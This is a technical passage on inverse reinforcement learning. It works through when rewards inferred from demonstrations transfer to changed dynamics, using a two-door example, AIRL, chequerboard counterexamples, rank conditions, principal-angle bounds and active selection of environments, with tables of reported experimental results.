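Under the true reward, door a is the better choice until $\varepsilon$ reaches one half. But $g-h$ can be arbitrarily large, and then a tiny $\varepsilon$ reverses the choice. For example, a learner might infer a reward of 100 for room G and a penalty of 89.1 for taking door a. With reliable doors, door a is worth $-89.1+90=0.9$, so this reward fits the demonstrations. With 1% noise, door a is worth 0 and door b is worth 0.9.

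| Reward that the agent plans with | Lead of door a, old doors | Lead with 1% noise | Lead after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for room G (the true reward) | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 for taking door a | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 for room G, −89.1 for taking door a | 0.9 | −0.9 | −179.1 |

The agent with the third reward still does well after the swap, but in the slightly noisy environment it takes door b and earns a true reward of 0.009. A clone that always takes door a earns 0.891, because the change is so small that copying is still optimal. Inferring a reward and replanning therefore does far worse than copying here. The guarantee for nearly correct rewards does not apply, because a reward can fit the demonstrations and still differ from the true reward by any amount.

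Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for all three kinds of demonstrator and for any change in the dynamics, even in a single state. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, by how differently the rewards rank policies in a given environment. However small the change in the dynamics, and whatever behaviour the observer has seen, the rewards that fit that behaviour include pairs at distance 1 in the new environment.

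They prove the same for a change of discount factor, if the agent's actions affect where it goes. Even shaping of the form $R(s,a,s')$ is unsafe in this case, because its terms cancel only if the agent discounts at the rate that the shaping assumes. In their example, an agent can go from state $s_0$ directly to $s_2$ or visit $s_1$ on the way. Suppose that visiting $s_1$ is truly better by 1, and that the learner's reward adds a penalty of 180 for entering $s_1$ and a bonus of 200 for leaving it. At $\gamma=0.9$ the penalty and the discounted bonus cancel exactly. At $\gamma=0.89$ the discounted bonus is only 178, so the visit looks worse by 1, and the agent goes directly to $s_2$.

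For rewards of the form $R(s,a,s')$, Skalse and Abate show that knowing the reward up to shaping and a positive multiple is enough for safe transfer to any dynamics, if the discount factor is unchanged. The learner can't get this much from demonstrations, because they also leave S′-redistribution undetermined. For rewards of the form $R(s,a)$, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report from their earlier work that the learner must know the reward up to a constant for it to transfer exactly to every small variation around some set of dynamics. This requirement is stricter because shaping in this form includes the old transition probabilities.

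### Which predictions survive

Economists who do structural estimation have also long known that choices alone do not determine the payoffs. Their models of dynamic discrete choice, such as Rust's model of Harold Zurcher, usually lead to the same softmax as the entropy-regularised demonstrator. In these models the randomness comes from changes in payoffs that the decision maker sees and the economist does not. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues asked which counterfactuals (predictions about behaviour under changed conditions) the choices still determine.

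Some counterfactual predictions are the same for every payoff function that fits. If someone charges a fee of 0.5 for using door a, its lead falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the demonstrator will take it about 60% of the time. The economist can predict this without knowing whether the original reward was for the door or the room. Other predictions depend on which it was. If someone doubles any reward in room G, the demonstrator will take door a 86% of the time if the true reward is in the room, but still 71% if it is on the door. Predictions about a change in the dynamics, such as swapping the doors, generally depend on this too.

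This distinction matters because economists often fill the gap by setting the payoff of one action in each state to zero. If an economist does this for door b at the start and for the only action in each room, the remaining payoff is 0.9 for door a, which is the reward that fails after the swap. This convention gives the right prediction for the fee but the wrong one for the swap, even though it fits the data perfectly in both cases.

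The same applies to Zurcher's engines. A higher engine price lowers the payoff of replacing an engine by a known amount, so an economist who knows how much weight Zurcher gives a dollar can work out his response from his past choices. If engines began to wear out faster, the dynamics would change, and predicting his response would generally require assumptions about payoffs that the economist could not check against the replacement records.

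### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Skalse and Abate's theorems are worst-case results: they prove that some reward that fits the demonstrations transfers badly. An IRL algorithm returns only one reward, and the theorems don't determine how often it will be a bad one. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, say more cautiously that rewards that explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting.

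The worst cases for small changes require very large rewards that nearly cancel, such as 100 for the room and −89.1 for the door. A learner can exclude them if it knows a limit on the size of the reward. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, then $g-h$ is at most 2, and door a remains optimal under every reward that fits the behaviour at any noise level below 25%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a bounded set of possible rewards and require only that the policy be nearly optimal under the true reward. With this assumption and weaker requirement, they give a condition under which a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers to small changes in the dynamics. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, who allow rewards of any size.

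Skalse and Abate also suggest a way to go beyond the worst case. If the true reward is probably simple or sparse, and the learner looks for rewards of the same kind, then only the disagreement among such rewards matters. In the two-door example, exactly four rewards with a single non-zero number fit the demonstrations: 0.9 for taking door a, −0.9 for taking door b, 1 for being in room G, and −1 for being in room H. All four lead to door a at every noise level below one half, which is correct. After the swap, the two room rewards lead to the right door and the two door rewards lead to the wrong one.

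In this example, a preference for sparse rewards is enough to handle mild noise, but not a change that reverses the best action. To tell whether the reward depends on the doors or the rooms, the learner needs either an assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the state, or demonstrations from a second environment.

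## Rewards that depend only on the state

In the two-door example, a reward of 1 for being in room G and a reward of 0.9 for taking door a fit the demonstrations equally well. The second reward is misleading, and one way to exclude it is to allow only rewards that depend on the state, $R(s)$. The demonstrator chooses between the doors in the start state, so such a reward must be the same for both doors. The term $r_a-r_b$ is then zero, and taking door a 71% of the time implies that $g-h=1$. After the swap, an agent that plans with this reward correctly takes door b.

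This does not determine the level of the two rewards, so a reward of 0 for room G and −1 for room H also fits. Suppose again that door a jams and door b leads to G 40% of the time. Under this reward, door b is worth −0.54 and the jammed door is worth 0, so the agent keeps trying the jammed door. The demonstrator always ended up in one of the rooms, so we cannot infer from its choices how a room compares with staying outside.

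### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method around this restriction, known as AIRL. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given step came from the demonstrator or from the policy. The discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}},$$

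where $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is a score that the method learns. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the method records what it does.
2. The discriminator adjusts $f$ to separate the demonstrator's steps from the policy's.
3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which works out to $f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Maximising this is the same as maximising $f$ plus an entropy bonus with $\lambda=1$.

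AIRL needs no model of the dynamics, but it has to act in the demonstrator's environment many times.

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator's and the discriminator does no better than chance. Then $D=\tfrac12$ at every step, so $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is again the copied policy written as a reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that an observer could compute the same values directly from the demonstrator's choice probabilities.

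To separate the reward from the dynamics, Fu and colleagues split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

After training, the learner keeps $g$ as its reward and discards the other two terms, which are potential shaping. In the two-door example, $\log\pi$ is −0.34 for door a and −1.24 for door b. Since $g$ and $h$ at the start are the same for both doors, the difference of 0.9 has to come from $0.9\,h(s')$, which gives $h(G)-h(H)=1$. Each room has only one action, so $\log\pi=0$ there, and both rooms lead to the end of the episode, so $g(G)-g(H)$ must also be 1. The preference between the doors is therefore explained by the shaping terms, while $g$ contains the difference in reward between the rooms.

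### When the method recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set. This is an exact form of transfer, with no allowance for suboptimality. They prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant, and is therefore disentangled with respect to all dynamics, under four assumptions:

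- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in each state has one possible outcome.
- The dynamics are decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links carry over, so that if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other.
- Training has reached the point where $f$ equals $\log\pi$ for the demonstrator's policy.

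The proof is short. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ and deterministic dynamics, $\log\pi(a\mid s)=R(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Setting this equal to $f$ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma\big(h(s')-V(s')\big)=R(s)-V(s)-g(s)+h(s).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $s'$, so $h-V$ has the same value at every state that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. Because the links connect all the states, $h-V$ is constant, and therefore $g-R$ is constant too.

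In the two-door example, the start links G to H, but there is no state from which the agent could either enter a room or end the episode. The proof therefore fixes the difference between the rooms' rewards but not their overall level, so the jammed door can still mislead the learner.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward $R(s,a,s')$ disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a later method with a recovery theorem based on decomposability, repeats this claim. The converse is too strong, since shaping of the form $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the next state and is still harmless under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues' proof uses the example of a reward on actions, which fails when two actions swap outcomes, much like the reward for taking door a.

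### A chequerboard

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on a chequerboard, north, south, east or west, and cannot stand still. The true reward is 1 on a black goal square and 0 elsewhere. Every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no square leads to both colours, and decomposability therefore fails.

Now add 10 to the reward of every white square. An agent that starts on white will be on white at every second step, whatever it does, so with $\gamma=0.9$ it collects an extra

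$$10+10\gamma^2+10\gamma^4+\dots=\frac{10}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 52.6.$$

An agent that starts on black collects an extra 47.4. Since these amounts are the same for every policy, the demonstrator would behave the same way under both rewards. Both depend only on the state, so restricting rewards to $R(s)$ does not help choose between them.

If someone then adds an action that lets the agent stay where it is, an agent trained on the true reward should go to the goal and stay there, earning 1 at every step. Under the altered reward, the agent earns 10 at every step by staying on any white square, so it does that and never settles on the goal.

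Moving the walls would do no harm, because every move would still change colour. The altered reward fails only in environments that break this pattern. If the demonstrator had been able to stand still on even one square, that square would have led to both colours and linked them. Fu and colleagues suggest satisfying decomposability in a similar way, by letting the agent stay put in every state of an environment where it can get from any state to any other.

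### Dynamics with an element of chance

Another theorem by Fu and colleagues does not assume deterministic dynamics. It states that if the dynamics are decomposable, any state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy is disentangled. The proof requires a certain function of the state to have the same value at every possible next state. When outcomes are random, however, the demonstrator's policy only requires the function's average over next states to be the same for every action.

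An environment from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that the difference matters. It has two states, 0 and 1, and the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. Either state can be followed by 0 or 1, so the two are linked. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Since actions have no effect, the demonstrator chooses between them at random, and would do the same if the reward were −1 in state 1. If new dynamics let the agent choose to remain in state 1, it would do so when maximizing the true reward but leave when maximizing the reversed one.

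Kang gives the exact condition for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant from a demonstrator's policy. Take a function $\Phi$ of the state and ask whether its expected value at the next step,

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s'),$$

is the same for every action $a$ available in $s$, for each state $s$. Constant functions always pass. The reward is recoverable if and only if no other function does. On the chequerboard, a function that is 1 on white and 0 on black passes, so recovery fails. In the environment where actions have no effect, every function passes.

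### When acting has a cost

The restriction to $R(s)$ also assumes that the demonstrator cares only about which states it reaches, not about the actions it takes. This assumption is false when the demonstrator also wants to limit effort or fuel costs.

Suppose that door a is heavy and that pushing it gives the demonstrator a reward of −2, while being in room G still gives a reward of 1. The value of door a is then $2-0.9=1.1$ lower than that of door b, and a demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ chooses door a only 25% of the time. A learner that allows only state rewards has to attribute this preference to the rooms, so it infers that the reward for being in H is about 1.22 higher than the reward for being in G. After the doors are swapped, it pushes the heavy door to get into H, which has a true value of −2. Door b would have led to G, for a value of 0.9.

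Recording the last action as part of the state lets a state reward include a penalty for pushing a door, but it also makes "in G, having taken door a" and "in G, having taken door b" different states. The demonstrator never visited the second before the swap, so the learner again has no evidence about its reward. A learner that has to allow for action penalties needs other evidence, such as demonstrations under several different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) selects these demonstrations so that fewer are needed.

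Restricting the reward to states may hurt performance even when the environment doesn't change. When Fu and colleagues used AIRL only to imitate a running half cheetah, it scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions and 891.9 with a reward on states alone, compared with 1,811.2 for the demonstrator. Standard versions of this task penalize motor effort, which could explain part of the gap, though Fu and colleagues do not test this. On three other tasks, the restriction lowered the score much less.

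### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer on small random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action in one state earned a reward of 1. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and after the dynamics changed the agent did as well as it would have with the true reward. The agent did only slightly better than one that acted at random when the learned reward also depended on the action.

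They then ran two larger simulations. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training, a wall forces it to go round on the left, and in the test it has to go round on the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and in the test two of its front legs are shrunken and disabled. In each case, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations in the original environment, then trained a new policy on that reward in the altered one. They compared this with copying a policy learned by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also uses a classifier but does not recover a reward. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

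| What the agent uses in the altered environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward. The reward that depended on both states and actions led the agent along the old route, into the wall, and scored slightly below the copied policy. The theory predicts this pattern. An older method that evaluates whole trajectories scored about −40 on both tasks with either form of reward, but it also had trouble learning the original tasks, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

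The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, a gait it had never been shown. But it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward, which is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' description of the results as optimal or near-optimal. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated both tests and found the same ranking with a smaller gap. The scores were −8.07 against −19.28 in the maze, and 175.51 against 46.12 for the ant.

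Two details of the original set-up probably helped. Fu and colleagues made $g$ a linear function in the continuous tasks, which limited the rewards the learner could choose from. They also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 versions of the policy. Without those samples, the reward at the end of training tends to reflect only how the demonstrator differs from an already good policy, so it gives little guidance to a policy trained from scratch.

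In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) tried to make AIRL more efficient by training the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. His agent completed the altered maze, though its results varied widely between runs, and failed with the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the leg lengths in the test may have favoured the original method. With the true reward, SAC reached an average score of 1,089 on the disabled ant, more than three times the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues got with an older algorithm. If both papers scored the ant in the same way, the reward that Fu and colleagues learned brought it to about an eighth of the score SAC reached with the true reward.

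### Random matrices and how often transfer works

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such failures are not the fault of AIRL's state-only reward. They find decomposability too restrictive and hard to check, and replace it with a condition on a single matrix. Let $P$ give the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows the demonstrator's policy, and let $n$ be the number of states. For a discount factor close to 1, they claim that the learned reward is correct up to a constant exactly when

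$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=n-1.$$

Since $P$ is usually unknown, Zhang and colleagues ask how likely a random matrix is to meet this condition. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible set of next-state probabilities as equally likely, and let the number of states $n$ grow without limit. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. They prove that $P-I$ has one singular value of zero, while the others approach 1 as $n$ grows, differing from it by at most order $n^{-1/4}$. The probability that the condition holds therefore approaches 1. They extend the result to environments with a few obstacles, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with it.

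The mathematics of the random matrices may be sound, but the rank condition does not guarantee a correct reward. The smallest chequerboard has one white square and one black, and the agent alternates between them. Then

$$P-I=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, as the condition requires. Yet adding 10 to the white square still changes no behaviour. Larger chequerboards meet the condition as well, provided that the agent can get from every square to every other, and so does the environment in which actions have no effect. The error is in the step from the rank to the reward. Zhang and colleagues write the difference between the learned and the true reward as $b=(\gamma P-I)f$, where $f$ is an unknown function of the state, and conclude from the rank that $f$ is constant. This follows only if $b$ is already zero. Averaging over the policy also discards the differences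 between actions, on which Kang's condition depends.

Random dynamics usually satisfy Kang's condition. If an agent has two actions, each with its own randomly drawn transition probabilities, with probability 1 only constant functions have the same expected next value under both actions. An observer who knew the demonstrator's policy exactly could therefore recover a state-only reward in almost every environment of this kind. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' success in an environment with 16 states and random transitions.

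But in a large environment of this kind, actions hardly matter, because each one leads to any of the $n$ states with a probability of around $1/n$. Suppose there are 2,500 states, and the reward is 1 in a random half of them and −1 in the rest. The expected reward at the next step then typically differs by only about 0.03 between two actions. A demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ would choose the better one between 50% and 51% of the time, and an observer would need thousands of recordings in each state to notice. For a robot or an agent in a maze, a step leads to only a few nearby states, and the regular patterns that prevent recovery on the chequerboard are more likely. The analysis therefore gives no useful estimate of how often state-only rewards transfer in practice.

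In more informative experiments, Zhang and colleagues learned rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses only fresh experience from the current policy, and then used SAC to train a new policy on the learned reward. They tested this on the original maze and ant, two harder mazes, and an ant with legs twice as long. In all five tests, the agent came close to the performance of one trained with SAC on the true reward. When Zhang and colleagues also used SAC to learn the reward, as in Arnob's work, the agents did poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests the combination of PPO and SAC with rewards saved at six points late in training, and reports consistently good results on the maze and the ant.

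So part of the learned reward's apparent failure was a failure to plan well with it, which concerns premise 5 of the transfer argument rather than premise 3. However, these results come from variants of two simulated tasks, both with a goal that a reward on states can describe well, such as reaching a place or moving forwards.

Researchers still treat state-only rewards as a sensible default. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as usually more suited to transfer, and uses two methods that learn them as baselines in its transfer tests. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) are less confident about IRL in general, and call reward transfer unreliable when an agent meets a new combination of dynamics and goal. Their method learns separate representations of the dynamics and the goal from observations, and they report that it transfers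 better than existing methods in continuous control and simulated robotics. It uses limited supervision in the new setting, whereas AIRL's learned reward has to work there without new demonstrations.

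## Learning one reward from several environments

A restriction to state rewards works for the two doors only because the demonstrator really does care about the rooms. A learner can avoid that assumption by watching the demonstrator again after someone swaps the doors. With the original doors, the split of 71 to 29 shows that

$$(r_a-r_b)+0.9\,(g-h)=0.9.$$

After the swap, the same demonstrator takes door b 71% of the time, so

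$$(r_a-r_b)-0.9\,(g-h)=-0.9.$$

Adding the equations gives $r_a=r_b$, and subtracting them gives $g-h=1$, so the reward is for the room rather than the door. If door a had been heavy, the same method would have given a reward of −2 for pushing it, as well as the difference of 1 between the rooms. The two sets of recordings don't show how the reward for entering a room compares with the reward for staying outside. Recordings from a third environment, in which one door jams, would show this.

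### Tasks that the learner designs

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person has a fixed reward function over states, which might cover courtesy towards other drivers. Each task adds a reward that the agent knows, such as one for parallel parking. An agent that maximised only the parking reward might box in the neighbouring cars.

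The person in this model is perfectly optimal, so each choice shows only which option is better. But an agent that can design the tasks can measure the reward to any accuracy. It gives every state two actions, one that stays there and one that moves permanently to a reference state with a reward of 0. It adds a known amount $R(s)$ to the person's own reward $\theta(s)$, and the person stays if $\theta(s)+R(s)$ is positive.

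Suppose that $\theta(s)=0.3$ and that the agent knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With $R(s)=0$ the person stays, so $\theta(s)$ is at least 0. With $R(s)=-0.5$ the person leaves, so it is at most 0.5, and with $R(s)=-0.25$ the person stays, so it is at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the interval in every state at once. Seven demonstrations therefore locate all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are. (A demonstration here shows what the person would do from every state, which is far more than a single recording.)

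According to Amin and colleagues, a slightly longer proof works when the agent can change only the dynamics. For example, suppose one action keeps the person in state $s$ forever, and another leads permanently to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst state otherwise. The value of $p$ at which the person switches between the two actions gives the reward of $s$ on a scale from worst to best.

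Few learners can design their tasks so freely. Amin and colleagues therefore also let an adversary choose the tasks, and count how often the agent makes a mistake, meaning that it loses more than $\varepsilon$ per step on average. After each mistake the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. A mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. If the reward has $d$ unknown numbers, this can happen at most

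$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

times. For ten unknown numbers and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can keep the worst case below the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The agent may never learn the reward under this arrangement. If the adversary sets the same task every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes. It errs only when a new task depends on a part of the reward that earlier tasks did not reveal, and the demonstration it then gets reveals something about that part.

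### The rank condition for two environments

Amin and colleagues consider only rewards on states. When the reward can also depend on actions, an observer who knows an entropy-regularised demonstrator's policy under dynamics $P^0$ still cannot detect averaged shaping, an error of the form

$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for any function $v$. Under other dynamics $P^1$, the undetectable errors have the same form with $P^1$ in place of $P^0$ and some other function $w$. An error escapes detection in both environments only if one can write it in both ways. Constant errors always escape, because a constant $v$ gives a constant error under any dynamics.

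The rank condition tests whether any other errors escape. Let $n$ be the number of states and $E$ the matrix that copies a value for each state to all the actions in that state. The condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\;\;E-\gamma P^1\,\big]=2n-1.$$

The matrix has $n$ columns for $v$ and $n$ for $w$. Constants make one column redundant, so the rank is at most $2n-1$, and any lower rank leaves another error undetected. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit the result to Cao and colleagues and to the 2022 paper by Paul Rolland and colleagues on learning from multiple experts. In an MDP with 20 states and 5 actions, the reward has 100 unknown numbers. One environment leaves 20 of them free, while two environments whose matrix has rank $2n-1$ leave one.

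Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier work established that exact transfer to every small variation of some dynamics $P$ requires this much knowledge. Changing a single action shows why. Suppose the inferred reward has an error that is not constant but is harmless under $P$, so it equals the shaping term for some $v$. Now suppose one action in one state becomes slightly more likely to lead to a next state with a high $v$, and slightly less likely to lead to one with a low $v$. The other actions lead where they did before, and their errors already determine $v$. To stay harmless, the error for the altered action would have to change along with the average of $v$, but the inferred reward is fixed. The error is therefore no longer harmless, and the agent's policy differs from the one the true reward would give.

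Almost any two sets of dynamics meet the rank condition, even if they differ only by a tiny random amount, so the problem would be easy if observers knew policies exactly.

### A reversed reward that nearly fits

In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state environment, neither action has any effect and only state 1 has a reward. They add a second environment to show what can go wrong when the observer has only recordings, and set $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 25%, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$. Since state 1 is better, action 0 is worth about $0.9\beta$ less than action 1 in state 0, and the demonstrator takes it slightly less than half the time.

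This slight preference is enough to meet the rank condition. The first environment shows that both actions in a state have the same reward. The second shows how strongly the demonstrator prefers state 1 to state 0, which leaves only a constant unknown.

However, an observer has to measure the preference. If $\beta=0.01$, the demonstrator takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time. A demonstrator with the reversed reward, −1 in state 1, would take it 50.2% of the time. An observer would need about 190,000 recorded choices in that state to be 95% confident whether the true probability is above or below one half. With fewer, an algorithm could easily return the reversed reward, which fits the first environment perfectly and the second almost perfectly.

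Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that an agent with the reversed reward has a suboptimality of about 4.81 in a new environment where actions matter. The printed dynamics give a loss of only about 1.1, so there is probably a misprint. The figure of 4.81 is correct if an agent can never leave state 1 and can either stay in state 0 or move to state 1. In that case, an agent with the true reward moves from state 0 to state 1 with a probability of 79% at each step and can expect a value of 15.5 from state 0, including the bonuses for randomising. An agent with the reversed reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time and can expect 5.9. Both do equally well from state 1, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state, so the average loss is half the difference.

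### Angles between environments

The two-door example also shows that a learner needs far more data when the environments barely differ than when they differ in a useful way. To choose correctly after a swap, the learner has to estimate $g-h$, whose true value is 1, to within one half. If it can watch the demonstrator with both the original doors and the swapped ones, it needs about 46 recordings of each for 95% confidence. If the second environment is instead the original with 1% noise, it needs about 460,000 of each. An observer with perfect knowledge could find $g-h$ exactly from either pair of environments.

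Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are for this purpose. The undetectable errors in each environment form a subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane in more dimensions. Call the two subspaces $U_0$ and $U_1$. Their principal angles are defined one after another by

$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{u\in U_0,\;w\in U_1}\langle u,w\rangle,$$

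where $u$ and $w$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to the vectors chosen for earlier angles. The first angle is always zero, since both subspaces contain the constants. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle, $\theta_2$, is above zero. If $\theta_2$ is tiny, some error other than a constant is undetectable in one environment and almost undetectable in the other.

In the two-state example, $\theta_2$ is of the order of $\beta$. The chance of reaching state 0 is 75% in one environment and around 25% in the other, but actions have almost no effect in either, so nearly the same errors go undetected in both. The distance between two sets of dynamics is therefore a poor guide to how much a second demonstration will add.

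Their first theorem concerns a reward learned from two environments. Suppose that both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward. Then under any dynamics at all, an agent that plans with this reward has a suboptimality of at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The constant $\eta$ is larger when behaviour changes less in response to the reward, and $\sigma$ is larger when an error in the reward has a clearer effect on behaviour. Dividing by $\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ doubles the bound at $\theta_2=90°$ and multiplies it by about 13,000 at $\theta_2=1°$.

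Their other theorem concerns a reward learned from a single environment $P^0$. Under new dynamics $P$, the suboptimality is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\Big\},$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner allows, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle. More recordings reduce $\hat\varepsilon$ but have no effect on the term with the angle. The largest angle is small when the new dynamics are close to the old ones, so this guarantee covers small changes. A learner with one environment thus wants the new dynamics to resemble it, while a learner with two wants them to be as unlike each other as possible.

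Both theorems assume entropy regularisation or something similar, and that the agent visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The constants are also very large. In the first theorem, two of the factors alone multiply to about two trillion when there are two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and rewards of up to 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that the guarantees are worst-case. The theorems identify what transfer depends on, but they are no use for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

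Their experiment tests the dependence on the angle. An agent moves on a grid where the wind sometimes pushes it one square further. One demonstrator acts in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. When the wind was stronger, the second angle was larger, the learned reward was closer to the true one, and agents that planned with it did better in two new environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but changed which direction each action moved the agent. The experiment used between a thousand and a million demonstrations, which a simulated demonstrator can provide but a person realistically can't.

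### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

If demonstrations are hard to collect, the learner's choice of environments matters. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues give the learner a fixed list of environments with known dynamics. In each round, the learner picks one environment and receives one or more demonstrations recorded in it.

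Their method estimates, for every environment on the list, how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour there would respond to a change in each direction of the reward. It compares this with the information that existing recordings provide about the same direction, and picks the environment where a new recording would add the most. The current reward is also most likely to fail in that environment, because the agent's behaviour there depends on the directions the learner knows least about. The estimates are unreliable at first, so the method starts by going through the list in turn.

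For $n$ rounds of $m$ recordings, Villin and colleagues bound the suboptimality in any environment $P$, whether or not it is on the list, by

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}\right)+\mathcal O\!\left(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\right).$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of reward directions that the listed environments can together reveal, $d_\star$ is a similar number that allows for noise, and $B$ limits the size of the reward. The tilde means the formula leaves out logarithms. Doubling the number of recordings roughly halves the first term.

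The second term is a bias. The factor $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. It is zero for environments on the list. For others, it stays the same however many recordings the learner collects, so only changing the list can reduce the bias. For example, if every environment on the list had the original doors, the learner could not work out what to do after a swap, even from a million recordings.

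The bound for active selection does not grow with the number of environments. For a learner that cycles through the environments, the number of environments replaces $d_U$ in the bound. Active selection therefore has the better guarantee only when there are more environments than directions to learn.

### Results on random problems

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list had 10 environments with deterministic dynamics, and each learner received 100 recordings of 100 steps. They measured the worst suboptimality over 1,000 unseen environments with random outcomes and averaged it over 20 runs. In "uniformly diverse" lists, a reward learned in one environment transfers about equally poorly to each of the others. In "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some environments have much in common and others are isolated.

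They compared active selection with several other methods. An earlier method by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues chooses environments where the current reward estimate should perform worst. RIME, by Jongseong Chae and colleagues, trains a single policy to imitate demonstrators in many environments. GAIL, which Fu and colleagues used as a copied policy, serves here as a source of rewards. Lower scores are better:

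| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' selection | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL on each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL on one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL on one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning on one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
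| RIME, one policy from many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The scores are worst-case suboptimality multiplied by 100, with standard errors all below 0.5. On the uniformly diverse lists, the way an IRL learner chose among the ten environments made little difference, and active selection used them about equally. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, active selection reduced the worst loss by about a third compared with taking the environments in turn. It favoured environments that had much in common with the others, plus the most isolated one.

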